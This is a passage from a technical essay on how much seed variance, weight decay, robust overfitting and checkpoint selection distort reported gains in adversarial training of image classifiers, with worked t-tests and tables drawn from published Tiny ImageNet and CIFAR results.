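| MART | 39.70 ± 0.10 | 22.98 ± 0.14 | 17.18 ± 0.16 |
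| Cons-AT | 46.54 ± 0.14 | 22.58 ± 0.19 | 17.60 ± 0.23 |
| RAAT | 46.77 ± 0.13 | 22.63 ± 0.14 | 17.88 ± 0.12 |
| RAAT++ | 41.69 ± 0.11 | 22.92 ± 0.11 | 17.21 ± 0.09 |

The caption describes the results as averages of three runs but does not define ±. It most likely means the standard deviation across runs. If it were the standard error of the average, the standard deviation would be √3 times larger, or 0.35 points instead of 0.20 for PGD-AT under PGD-10. Each run's result comes from the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy, which may also affect the spread.

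Wang and colleagues report their improvements as relative percentages, which are easy to misread as points. Their +1.59% for AutoAttack is the relative gain of RAAT (17.88%) over Cons-AT (17.60%), the best of the four baselines. The absolute gain is 0.28 points, or 28 images. Compared with plain PGD-AT, RAAT gains 0.88 points under PGD-10 and 0.81 under AutoAttack, which is close to the gains that papers typically report.

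### When the averages differ by enough

The standard way to compare two sets of runs is a t-test. Suppose that each method has $k$ runs and that both have the same standard deviation $s$. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/k}$, and it is significant at the two-sided 5% level if it exceeds

$$\Delta_{\min}=t_{2k-2}\;s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}.$$

The multiplier $t_{2k-2}$ would be 1.96 if $s$ were known exactly. It is larger because $s$ is estimated from the same few runs. It is 2.78 with three runs per method, 2.31 with five and 2.10 with ten.

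| Runs per method | Smallest significant gain | For s = 0.3 points | For s = 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3s | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.5s | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 10 | 0.9s | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |

With three runs per method, a gain of exactly one point is therefore significant if the measured standard deviation is below about 0.44 points. When two methods have different spreads, $s$ is the root mean square of the two. Applied to Wang and colleagues' results, and taking ± as the standard deviation, the test gives the following:

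| Comparison | Attack | Gain (points) | Gain needed | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT over PGD-AT | PGD-10 | 0.88 | 0.39 | Yes |
| RAAT over PGD-AT | AutoAttack | 0.81 | 0.33 | Yes |
| RAAT over Cons-AT | PGD-10 | 0.05 | 0.38 | No |
| RAAT over Cons-AT | AutoAttack | 0.28 | 0.42 | No |
| PGD-AT over TRADES | AutoAttack | 0.47 | 0.67 | No |

RAAT's lead over PGD-AT is too large for seed variation to explain. It would remain significant even if the ± values were standard errors, which would raise the gains needed for significance to 0.68 and 0.58 points. The lead over Cons-AT could easily be due to chance. RAAT does better on a larger network, where RAAT++ leads MART, the best baseline there, by 1.05 points under AutoAttack, and only 0.23 points are needed for significance.

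PGD-AT's lead over TRADES is 1.95 times its standard error, just below the usual multiplier of 1.96 for 5% significance. But with three runs per method, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time rather than 5%.

Three runs can also miss a real improvement. If a method adds one point and the seed standard deviation is 0.5 points, a comparison with three runs each detects the gain only 46% of the time. Five runs each raise this to 79%. But at You and Lee's training time for PGD-AT, ten runs each of a baseline and an equally slow new method would take about 226 hours.

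### How well three runs measure the spread

Three results are very little to estimate a standard deviation from. If results vary between runs according to a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it:

| Runs | Interval for the true value | If the measured value is 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
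| 3 | 0.52s to 6.3s | 0.16 to 1.9 points |
| 5 | 0.60s to 2.9s | 0.18 to 0.86 points |
| 10 | 0.69s to 1.8s | 0.21 to 0.55 points |

PGD-AT's ±0.20 is therefore compatible with a true standard deviation across seeds from 0.10 to 1.26 points. The table is also no evidence that TRADES varies more than PGD-AT. With three runs each, one standard deviation must be more than six times the other for the difference to be significant. Even the largest and smallest standard deviations under AutoAttack, 0.38 for TRADES and 0.09 for RAAT++, differ by a factor of only about four.

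Pooling the methods gives a better estimate. If all six have the same seed standard deviation, their 18 runs together put it at 0.21 points under PGD-10, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.35. Wang and colleagues ran the same six methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which also have 10,000 test images each. Pooling those runs in the same way gives similar values, in points:

| Dataset | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
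|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Other laboratories sometimes report larger spreads. Wang and colleagues also list published AutoAttack results on CIFAR-100 for earlier methods, with spreads ranging from ±0.14 (HAT) to ±0.53 (MAIL). Assuming a seed standard deviation of 0.5 points is therefore pessimistic but not absurd.

The pooled figure is most useful for tables that give no spread. If a paper trains each method once, and its runs vary as much as Wang and colleagues' did, a gap between two networks must reach about 0.65 points to be significant, so a one-point gain would be significant. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, softened the training labels using a running average of the network's parameters. They raised AutoAttack accuracy on Tiny ImageNet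 from 18.06% to 19.46%, a gain of 1.40 points that seeds alone would be very unlikely to produce.

Smaller gaps in such tables are weak evidence that one method is better than another. *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) compares methods on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. Under PGD-20, its method scored 38.85% and the best two earlier methods scored 35.98% and 35.87%. The lead of 2.87 points is too large to put down to the seed, but the 0.11-point gap between the two earlier methods is too small to rank them. Results may also vary more between seeds when some classes have so few images, so a figure borrowed from balanced datasets is only a rough guide.

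### Lucky seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, searched for unusually good and bad seeds by training a small CIFAR-10 network, without attacks, from 10,000 different seeds for 30 seconds each. Clean accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. This 1.82-point range is larger than many published improvements. When he trained 500 networks for twice as long, the standard deviation was still 0.20 points. On ImageNet, he fine-tuned pretrained networks from 50 seeds each, and the standard deviation fell to about 0.1 points, with about half a point between the best and worst seeds.

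The range of 1.82 points is large mainly because it covers 10,000 seeds. The extremes of that many draws from a normal distribution typically lie almost eight standard deviations apart, which here is about 1.8 points. Two seeds chosen at random would differ by a point or more only about once in 500 times. Picard was concerned that researchers search seeds without meaning to, because every small change to a method during development also produces a new random run, and reviewers then favour the best results.

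Jordan's much larger experiment contradicts Picard's other conclusion, that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. He trained a similar network 60,000 times for 64 epochs, reaching an average clean accuracy of 94.42%, and split the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves of 5,000 images. If some seeds produced better networks, the runs that did well on one half would also do well on the other. But the best quarter of runs on the first half were on average only 0.02 points better than the other runs on the second, and the single best run was not above average there. The seeds that scored well on the first half had produced networks that happened to suit those 5,000 images.

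### The independent-errors model

Jordan explained the pattern by treating each image as a separate coin toss. Suppose that a share $\pi_i$ of all training runs gives a network that classifies image $i$ correctly. If a network's success on one image has no bearing on its success on any other, the variance of accuracy across runs is

$$\sigma_{\text{ind}}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(1-\pi_i).$$

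Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2% classified one CIFAR-10 test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If errors on the two images were independent, 21.97% of the networks would have classified both correctly, and 21.83% did. Of the nearly 50 million pairs of images in the test set, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points between runs, and Jordan observed 0.149. The small excess is informative. If some runs were better than others on images in general, their successes would rise and fall together, and accuracy would vary more than the formula predicts. Jordan proved that

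$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{new}}=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\sigma_{\text{observed}}^2-\sigma_{\text{ind}}^2\right)$$

is an unbiased estimate of the variance that would remain on an unlimited supply of new images. It gives a standard deviation of just 0.033 points. In terms of variance, about 95% of the variation between runs belonged to the test set and would vanish on a large enough one.

The binomial formula, $p(1-p)/n$, answers a different question, because it assumes a new sample of images each time, while repeated training runs all face the same images. Most of those images are either so easy that every run gets them right or so hard that every run gets them wrong, and they add nothing to the variation between runs. With $p$ as the average of the $\pi_i$, the two formulas are related by

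$$\sigma_{\text{ind}}^2=\frac{p(1-p)-\mathrm{Var}(\pi_i)}{n}.$$

The more the images differ in difficulty, the more the binomial formula overstates the variation between runs. In Jordan's experiment, it overstated the variance by a factor of about 2.5.

Suppose that, of 10,000 Tiny ImageNet images, the model classifies 1,500 correctly under attack in every run, 7,100 in none, and 1,400 in half the runs. Robust accuracy averages 22%, and the binomial standard deviation is 0.41 points. But only the 1,400 uncertain images vary, so the standard deviation between runs is √(1,400 × 0.25) ≈ 19 images, or 0.19 points, which is about what Wang and colleagues measured.

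Jordan also looked for a way to predict the spread without repeated training. For tasks with two classes, he found that the variance is close to the error rate divided by $2n$, and this held across 511 such tasks built from CIFAR-10. For more classes, he could prove only a lower limit, the error rate divided by $n$ times the number of classes. With 200 classes and 78% errors, that gives a standard deviation of at least 0.06 points, too low to be useful. The proof also assumes that among images that, for example, 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% are cats. This is unlikely to hold under attack, because an attack pushes images towards wrong labels.

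### Does this carry over to robust accuracy?

Jordan did not attack any of his networks. His method of estimating the variance on new images remains valid under attack, because its proof assumes nothing about what counts as an error. But several of his other findings give reason to doubt that the estimate would again be close to zero.

Accuracy varied more between runs when the test images were unlike the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated the standard deviation of accuracy between runs at 0.034 points on new images from the same source and 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects. Adversarial training includes attacked images, but those attacks target earlier versions of the network, and AutoAttack uses losses that PGD-AT never trains against. Attacked test images may therefore differ from the training images, as the sketches do.

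Unfinished training had a similar effect. After four epochs, the networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 points on the test set, and Jordan estimated that it would be 0.52 points on new images. Doubling the learning rate, which scales each parameter update, from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the variance on new images fivefold. Jordan lowered the rate steadily to zero, but Wang and colleagues keep it at its initial value for 100 of their 110 epochs, so their networks have much less time to settle at a low rate.

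Robust errors may also be less independent in principle. On many test images, an attack only just succeeds or only just fails. If a seed gives a network whose decision boundaries lie slightly further from the data, the network could gain on all of these images at once, and the same would happen on a new test set.

Anyone with several saved networks from one method could settle the matter by attacking them all and comparing two numbers. If errors are independent, two runs of the same method should differ on

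$$D_{\text{same}}=2n^2\sigma_{\text{ind}}^2$$

images on average, where D counts discordant images as before. A seed standard deviation of 0.21 points is 21 images, so the expected number is 2 × 21², or about 880. If two runs actually differed on only 500 images, independent errors would account for a standard deviation of just 16 images. The remaining 14, or 0.14 points, would be real differences in robustness between runs. Wang and colleagues' table does not contain the per-image results that this check requires.

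Jordan proved that, on average, the variance between runs is at least as large on a test set as on new images, so the real differences between runs have a standard deviation of at most about 0.21 points. The gap between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of at most about 0.30 points, less than a third of a one-point gain.

If errors do turn out to be nearly independent, the standard error in McNemar's test already covers the seed noise on individual images, because images whose result changes by chance between runs are among the discordant images it counts. The test would miss only the differences that affect a whole run at once, which were tiny for Jordan's clean networks. These differences can be much larger in language models. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on a task with 1,725 test items. The estimated standard deviation on new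 items was 0.21 points for the smaller model but 2.08 for the larger, whose training was unstable.

### What more runs cannot average out

A t-test across runs treats the 10,000 test images as fixed. It can show that one method does better on these images for most seeds, but no number of runs can show how both would do on other photographs. If errors are independent, the variance of the average gain, counted in images, splits into a part that shrinks with the number of runs $k$ and a part that does not:

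$$\mathrm{Var}\approx\frac{D_{\text{same}}}{k}+\left(D-D_{\text{same}}\right).$$

Here $D$ is the number of discordant images between one run of the baseline and one run of the new method. It exceeds $D_{\text{same}}$ because one method handles some images more reliably than the other, and a new sample might contain more or fewer of those images. The table gives the standard error of the gain, in percentage points, for $D_{\text{same}}=880$ and both ends of the range of $D$ estimated earlier for Tiny ImageNet.

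| Runs per method | D = 1,000 | D = 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Unlimited | 0.11 | 0.23 |

If the two methods succeed on nearly the same images, most of the uncertainty comes from seeds, and three runs remove a good part of it. If they succeed on different images, extra runs soon stop helping, and only a larger test set would reduce the error further. In both cases, a one-point gain is at least 2.7 standard errors even with a single run. Detecting a 0.4-point gain would take several runs in the first case and more test images in the second.

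Results also depend on arbitrary choices other than the seed and the test images. Bouthillier and colleagues measured several sources of variation on five tasks, including CIFAR-10. They changed one source at a time and trained 200 networks for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the starting parameters or the data order generally caused less than half as much, and the two had about the same effect. They also repeated the search for good training settings, such as the learning rate, 20 times with each of three search methods. On average, the choice of settings added as much variance as the starting parameters did.

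This matters because researchers normally choose the settings once and then repeat only the training. All the repeats share whatever luck that one search had, so their results are correlated. If $V$ is the variance of a single result and $\rho$ the average correlation between two results, the average of $k$ results has variance

$$\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V.$$

The first term falls towards zero as $k$ grows, but the second approaches $\rho V$. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 repeats would be no more precise than the average of two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found a similar limit when they varied only the starting parameters. Even on the task where this worked best, 100 runs estimated a method's performance no better than about two complete repetitions, each with a new hyperparameter search. Varying the data split, data order and augmentation as well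 gave much better estimates with no extra computation. On some tasks, 100 such runs were nearly as good as 100 complete repetitions, and they took 21 hours instead of 1,070.

Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated how often different decision rules give the wrong answer. One rule accepts a new method if it leads by at least the typical published improvement, about two standard deviations of a single result. With one run per method, this rule accepted about 10% of methods that were no better and missed about 75% of real improvements. With the average of 50 runs, it missed about 90%, because the required lead stayed the same while the noise shrank. They recommend counting how often the new method wins when both methods run under the same conditions, and accepting it if the win rate is significantly above 50% and could plausibly be 75% or more. This rule missed about 30% of real improvements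 and accepted about 5% of methods that were no better.

If results are normally distributed, a win rate of 75% corresponds to a gain of just under one standard deviation, or about 0.2 points when the seed standard deviation is 0.21 points. A method with a true one-point gain would therefore win almost every time. Three runs per method are still too few for a test that uses only the order of the results. Six results from two equal methods can fall into 20 equally likely orders, and one method takes all three top places in two of them, so even that outcome has a 10% probability of arising by chance. With four runs per method, the probability that one method takes all four top places by chance is 3%.

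Published figures for PGD-AT suggest that the settings matter even more on Tiny ImageNet. Four papers report AutoAttack accuracies for an 18-layer network trained this way: 16.42% (Gonçalves and colleagues), 17.07% (Wang and colleagues), 17.44% (You and Lee) and 18.06% (Wu and colleagues). These span 1.64 points, almost eight times the pooled seed standard deviation. Four runs that differed only in their seeds would typically span about 0.4 points, so most of the range must come from how each laboratory trained its baseline and which checkpoint it reported.

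## Training experiments: settings and choice of checkpoint

The four published baselines just mentioned are all called PGD-AT, but that name does not specify how long training lasts, how many images the network sees before each update, or how large the updates are. It also does not specify which saved state of the network, or checkpoint, to report. Each of these choices can change robust accuracy by more than one percentage point.

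### Seven points from weight decay

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings that 21 adversarial training methods used on CIFAR-10. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300, and the batch size (the number of images per update) from 32 to 256. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, was 0.0001 in four methods, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight.

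To measure how much such choices matter, Pang and colleagues trained networks with PGD-AT for 110 epochs and changed one setting at a time. They tested each network under PGD-10 with five restarts and under AutoAttack, and reported results for the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy. The table gives the results for a wide 34-layer network, in per cent.

| Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
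|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

Raising weight decay from the lowest value to the highest added 7.15 points of robust accuracy under PGD-10 and 5.76 under AutoAttack, far more than differences between seeds could explain. Clean accuracy barely changed, so tuning weight decay on clean images would give no reason to prefer one value. With low weight decay, the network learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because the highest value still gave the best robust accuracy when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate before overfitting began.

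Two widely used sets of defaults have different weight decay: 0.0002 in the published TRADES code and 0.0005 in the 2020 implementation of PGD-AT by Rice and colleagues. They also differ in how the training attack starts and in how the network normalises its activations during that attack. Pang and colleagues put the total effect of these differences at about 5 points of robust accuracy. In the table above, weight decay alone accounts for 4.52 of those points.

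The next table uses their results to show how this affects a comparison of the two methods. It gives TRADES's lead over PGD-AT under PGD-10, in percentage points, for the same wide network.

| | PGD-AT with 0.0002 | PGD-AT with 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| **TRADES with 0.0002** | 2.52 | −2.00 |
| **TRADES with 0.0005** | 5.33 | 0.81 |

Depending on the weight decay chosen for each method, TRADES can appear two points worse than PGD-AT or five points better, even with every accuracy reported correctly. Only the comparisons with equal weight decay are fair, and the size of the gain varies even among those. The pattern is the same under AutoAttack, where TRADES leads by 2.22 and 1.64 points when the weight decay is equal.

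Most other settings matter less. For an 18-layer network with a PGD-10 accuracy of 53.58%, Pang and colleagues found these changes:

| Change from the default | Effect under PGD-10 (points) |
|---|---|
| Adam optimiser instead of gradient descent with momentum | −4.71 |
| Batch size 512 instead of 128 | −2.89 |
| Batch size 512, with the learning rate scaled up to match | −0.22 |
| Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 15 epochs | −0.29 |
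| Smooth activation function (Softplus) | +0.72 |
| Label smoothing of 0.3 | +0.76 |

Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class. Its effect, like that of the smooth activation function, is nearly as large as the gains reported for new methods. The smaller effects in the table are hard to interpret because Pang and colleagues give one figure per setting and no spread across seeds. The settings also interact. Raising the learning rate with the batch size recovers almost all the accuracy lost with large batches, so changing one setting at a time can exaggerate its importance.

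Sensitivity to weight decay also depends on the method. Raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 gained only 1.01 and 1.24 points for two faster methods that trained for 15 and 24 epochs. Pang and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets, and none of these experiments used Tiny ImageNet. Still, the experiments show that a difference of several points can come from a setting that many papers mention only briefly.

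### Comparisons under a common procedure

One remedy is to retrain the competing methods in one code base. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) does this for two methods designed to increase the distance between each training image and the nearest decision boundary. The simpler method, by Elsayed and colleagues, estimates that distance from a single gradient calculation. The other, DyART, searches for the boundary step by step and penalises small distances more heavily. Brooks and colleagues trained one 16-layer architecture on CIFAR-10 and added parts of DyART to the simpler method one by one.

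Their results depend heavily on the weight of the distance penalty relative to the ordinary loss. The simpler method with an initial period of ordinary training had an accuracy of 27.64% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Adding DyART's exponential penalty gave 26.78% at a weight of 25 and 49.26% at a weight of 1,000. Brooks and colleagues credit the exponential penalty with much of the improvement, but they never tried a weight of 1,000 with the original penalty. The best weight they found for that penalty was 25, the highest they tried. The two penalties also have different scales, so equal weights aren't strictly comparable. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain comes from the new penalty and how much from the larger weight.

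A weak attack can make a comparison misleading even when the models share a training procedure. AutoAttack reduced the model with 49.26% robust accuracy to 0.13%, while full DyART, which scored only 33.52% under the cross-entropy attack, kept 33.24%.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering more than twenty fast methods. Each was trained from three seeds on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with the same network, learning-rate schedule and number of epochs for every method on a dataset. The CIFAR-10 results show how much the choice of baseline matters even when these settings are matched. They include plain PGD-AT and a version with weight averaging, which is tested using a running average of the network's parameters instead of the latest ones. The table gives the results for both and for FGSM-PGI, in per cent.

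| Method | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 48.35 ± 0.18 | 44.33 ± 0.08 |
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 55.05 ± 0.34 | 50.49 ± 0.15 |
| FGSM-PGI | 56.43 ± 0.18 | 49.89 ± 0.08 |

FGSM-PGI leads plain PGD-AT by 8.08 points under PGD-10 and by 5.56 under AutoAttack. Against PGD-AT with weight averaging, it leads by 1.38 points under PGD-10 and trails by 0.60 under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao say they applied weight averaging to every method, but they list the averaged PGD-AT in a separate row, which implies that plain PGD-AT went without it. If so, the averaged version is the fair comparison, and most of FGSM-PGI's apparent advantage comes from the averaging.

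Shared settings can also suit one method better than another. The method ELLE scored 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points across three runs, about what we would expect if two runs succeeded and one lost nearly all its robustness. Fast methods are prone to such collapses. ELLE may be unstable in general or only with these settings. Finding out which would require tuning each method separately, which would bring back the problem that shared settings were meant to solve.

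### Robust overfitting

Longer adversarial training can lower robust accuracy on the test set, whereas extra epochs rarely hurt test accuracy in ordinary training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a PGD-AT network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, lowering the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. PGD-10 accuracy on the test set rose to 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell for the rest of training to 48.6%, even though the network kept getting better at resisting attacks on the training images. They call this robust overfitting.

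They found it on every dataset they tried. The table converts their robust error rates into accuracies, in per cent. The last column of accuracies is an average over the final five epochs.

| Dataset | Budget | Best | End of training | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
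| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

Neither a smoother learning rate schedule nor larger networks prevented the decline. Several standard remedies for overfitting reduced it, but none alone did better than early stopping, which means keeping a checkpoint from before the decline.

Early stopping had already distorted comparisons. TRADES's published result relied on it, as the code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES train to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. They also stopped PGD-AT early, and it reached 57.7% under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, compared with the 56.6% reported there. They concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of nearly all the newer methods.

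But their comparison was also flawed, because PGD-AT had the better weight decay. When Pang and colleagues kept the best checkpoint for both methods and gave both the same weight decay, TRADES led again. As researchers removed differences in training one at a time, TRADES went from a large advantage to a small disadvantage and then to a modest advantage.

### Best and last checkpoints on Tiny ImageNet

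Since 2020, many papers have reported two checkpoints per run, the best and the last. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does so for eleven methods on Tiny ImageNet. The paper's own method, DDG, trains on one-step attacks. It allows larger perturbations on images that the network classifies with high confidence and smaller ones on images it classifies with low confidence, and it adjusts the training labels when the network misclassifies an image. All the methods train an 18-layer network for 110 epochs. "Best" is the epoch with the highest PGD-10 accuracy, and "final" is the last epoch.

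The table gives six of the eleven, as percentages. FGSM-SDI and TDAT are other fast methods, and LAS-AWP is a slower method that trains on ten-step attacks.

| Method | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, last | Drop | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 20.93 | 12.36 | 8.57 | 15.53 | 9.26 | 6.27 |
| FGSM-SDI | 20.60 | 17.27 | 3.33 | 15.43 | 12.47 | 2.96 |
| FGSM-PGI | 23.27 | 21.51 | 1.76 | 17.00 | 14.86 | 2.14 |
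| TDAT | 23.98 | 23.29 | 0.69 | 16.64 | 15.87 | 0.77 |
| DDG | 24.35 | 23.64 | 0.71 | 16.85 | 15.94 | 0.91 |
| LAS-AWP | 24.10 | 24.10 | 0.00 | 18.21 | 18.21 | 0.00 |

DDG's drop from 24.35% to 23.64% is small compared with MART's, and Zhao and colleagues describe its training as stable. The drop is still 0.71 points, more than two thirds of a one-point gain. Four of the eleven methods, including LAS-AWP, have identical figures for both checkpoints, so either their last epoch was also their best or only one checkpoint was available.

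DDG's advantage depends on the attack and the checkpoint. Under PGD-10, it leads FGSM-PGI by 1.08 points at the best checkpoints and by 2.13 at the last. Under AutoAttack, it trails FGSM-PGI by 0.15 points at the best checkpoints and leads by 1.08 at the last. It leads LAS-AWP by 0.25 points under PGD-10 at the best checkpoints, but trails by 0.46 at the last, and by more than a point under AutoAttack at both. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last would be more misleading. DDG's best checkpoint leads FGSM-PGI's last by 2.84 points, but much of that lead comes from stopping one run earlier than the other.

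The right column to use depends on the purpose. A user who can stop training early gets the model in the best column, so MART's collapse need not matter to them. The last column shows the result of training for a fixed time without testing the network against attacks along the way. The last checkpoint can also have higher clean accuracy. DDG's rises from 43.44% at the best checkpoint to 44.83%, and FGSM-PGI's rises by 2.15 points.

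### When the same images choose and score

To find the best checkpoint, a researcher must attack each candidate on a set of labelled images. On Tiny ImageNet, the obvious choice is the official validation set of 10,000 images, which researchers also use to report accuracy. The checkpoint that scores highest may owe its lead partly to greater robustness and partly to chance, because it happens to do well on these particular images. The chance advantage would disappear on new images, so the reported accuracy is too high on average.

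Papers often don't state which images were used to choose the checkpoint. Rice and colleagues say that they used the test set to select the best figures in their main results, and that TRADES did the same. Zhao and colleagues, and Pang and colleagues in their main experiments, choose by PGD-10 accuracy and describe no separate set of images for this. Brooks and colleagues set aside 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and chose checkpoints by PGD accuracy on 1,024 of them. They also say that they used validation accuracy to decide which models to report, but the caption of their results mentions the test set. These few papers can't show how common selection on the test set is in the field, but a reader who finds only the words "best checkpoint" should assume that it may have been chosen that way.

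Holding out part of the training set before training begins makes it possible to choose a checkpoint without using the test set. Rice and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by setting aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images. The checkpoint that did best on those images had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself. Choosing the checkpoint on held-out images therefore lowered the reported figure by only 0.2 points in this run, and Rice and colleagues urged others to follow the same procedure. Pan and Yao do so, holding out 2,000 of Tiny ImageNet's 100,000 training images.

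A held-out set of 2,000 images is small, but the selected checkpoint doesn't have to be the very best one. If two neighbouring checkpoints disagree on 5% of images under attack, or 100 of the 2,000, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of ten images, or 0.5 points, from chance alone. Choosing between checkpoints that are 0.3 points apart will therefore often go wrong, and the resulting model will be slightly less robust than the best one available. A fall of eight points like MART's will be easy to detect. Most importantly, mistakes in the choice don't bias the reported accuracy, because the 10,000 test images weren't used to make it.

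Fixing the checkpoint in advance, for instance at the last epoch, avoids the bias without holding out any images. It can still favour one method over another because methods peak at different times.

### The best of several equal candidates

The size of the bias depends on how many candidates there are and how much their measured accuracies vary by chance. Suppose that $m$ networks are equally robust, and that their measured accuracies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the highest of them exceeds the mean by $c_m\sigma$, where

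$$c_m=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,m\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{m-1}\,dz.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a draw below $z$. The highest draw equals $z$ when one of the $m$ draws equals $z$ and the other $m-1$ fall below it, which gives the integrand. For 5, 10 and 20 candidates, $c_m$ is 1.16, 1.54 and 1.87.

With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, slightly more than the pooled seed standard deviation on Tiny ImageNet, the best of ten independent candidates is expected to score 0.46 points above the mean. Two single networks with this standard deviation would have to differ by 0.83 points for the gap to be significant. Choosing the best of ten therefore gives a method with no advantage an expected gain of more than half the significant gap. A bias of a full point would require more than 1,000 independent candidates.

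Independent candidates could be networks from different seeds or, roughly, variants of a loss function that make no real difference. Checkpoints from one run are more alike. Two neighbouring epochs share almost all of their history, and late in training the learning rate is so low that the parameters hardly change between them. If one checkpoint happens to suit the test images, its neighbours probably do too, which leaves less variation to choose from. When every pair of candidates has a correlation $\rho$, part of each candidate's luck is common to all of them and raises the mean as much as the maximum. Only the remainder helps the winner, and the expected excess becomes

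$$c_m\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

The table uses σ = 0.3 points and, for the last column, an illustrative correlation of 0.8.

| Candidates | Excess in standard deviations | Independent candidates (points) | Correlation of 0.8 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The formula assumes that all candidate checkpoints are equally robust, but robust overfitting makes later checkpoints less robust. Of MART's 110 checkpoints, those near the end are too far below the peak to be selected as the best, so the number of plausible candidates is much smaller than the number of epochs. Most of MART's 8.57-point gap between the best and last checkpoints is a true loss of robustness. For a method with a 0.7-point gap, like DDG, chance could account for a substantial part of the gap.

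The bias also depends on the attack. When a checkpoint is chosen for its PGD-10 accuracy, luck inflates that accuracy more than it inflates the AutoAttack accuracy. The AutoAttack accuracy is still somewhat inflated because both attacks use the same images.

### Equal and unequal treatment

If a paper reports the best of ten similar candidates for both the baseline and the new method, both accuracies are about 0.46 points too high, but the expected gain is unaffected. The common practice of choosing checkpoints on test images therefore does limited harm to the comparison, provided that the paper trains the baseline itself and treats it in the same way. The bias still affects comparisons of either accuracy with figures from elsewhere.

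The gains from selection cancel only if both methods use the same rule and have the same number of checkpoints near their peak. A method that hardly overfits might have twenty such checkpoints, while one that overfits quickly has five. If the checkpoints' sampling errors were independent, the first method would gain 0.21 points more from selection than the second. If the errors were correlated, the difference would be somewhat smaller. If a paper instead copies the baseline from a single run without selection and reports the best of 20 seeds for its own method, selection inflates the new method's advantage by the full 0.56 points.

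Choosing checkpoints the same way for both methods does not remove the randomness of the choice. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares its method, RPAT++, with an earlier method, ReBAT, on CIFAR-10. At the best checkpoints, RPAT++ leads by 0.50 points under PGD-20 and by 0.28 under AutoAttack. At the last checkpoints, it trails by 0.01 under PGD-20 and leads by 0.01 under AutoAttack. Both methods were treated the same way, but RPAT++ leads by more than 0.01 points only at the best checkpoints, which is weak evidence of greater robustness.

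Unequal tuning is harder to correct for, because it combines luck with real improvement. A researcher who tries 20 configurations of a new method on the test images gains up to 0.56 points by chance, as before, but some configurations will also be truly better than others. Held-out images remove only the gain from chance, and the baseline might have improved just as much with the same tuning. Even settings that seem harmless can matter. When Zhao and colleagues varied two of DDG's own settings on CIFAR-10, PGD accuracy stayed within half a point of 60%, an influence they call modest although the full range is one point.

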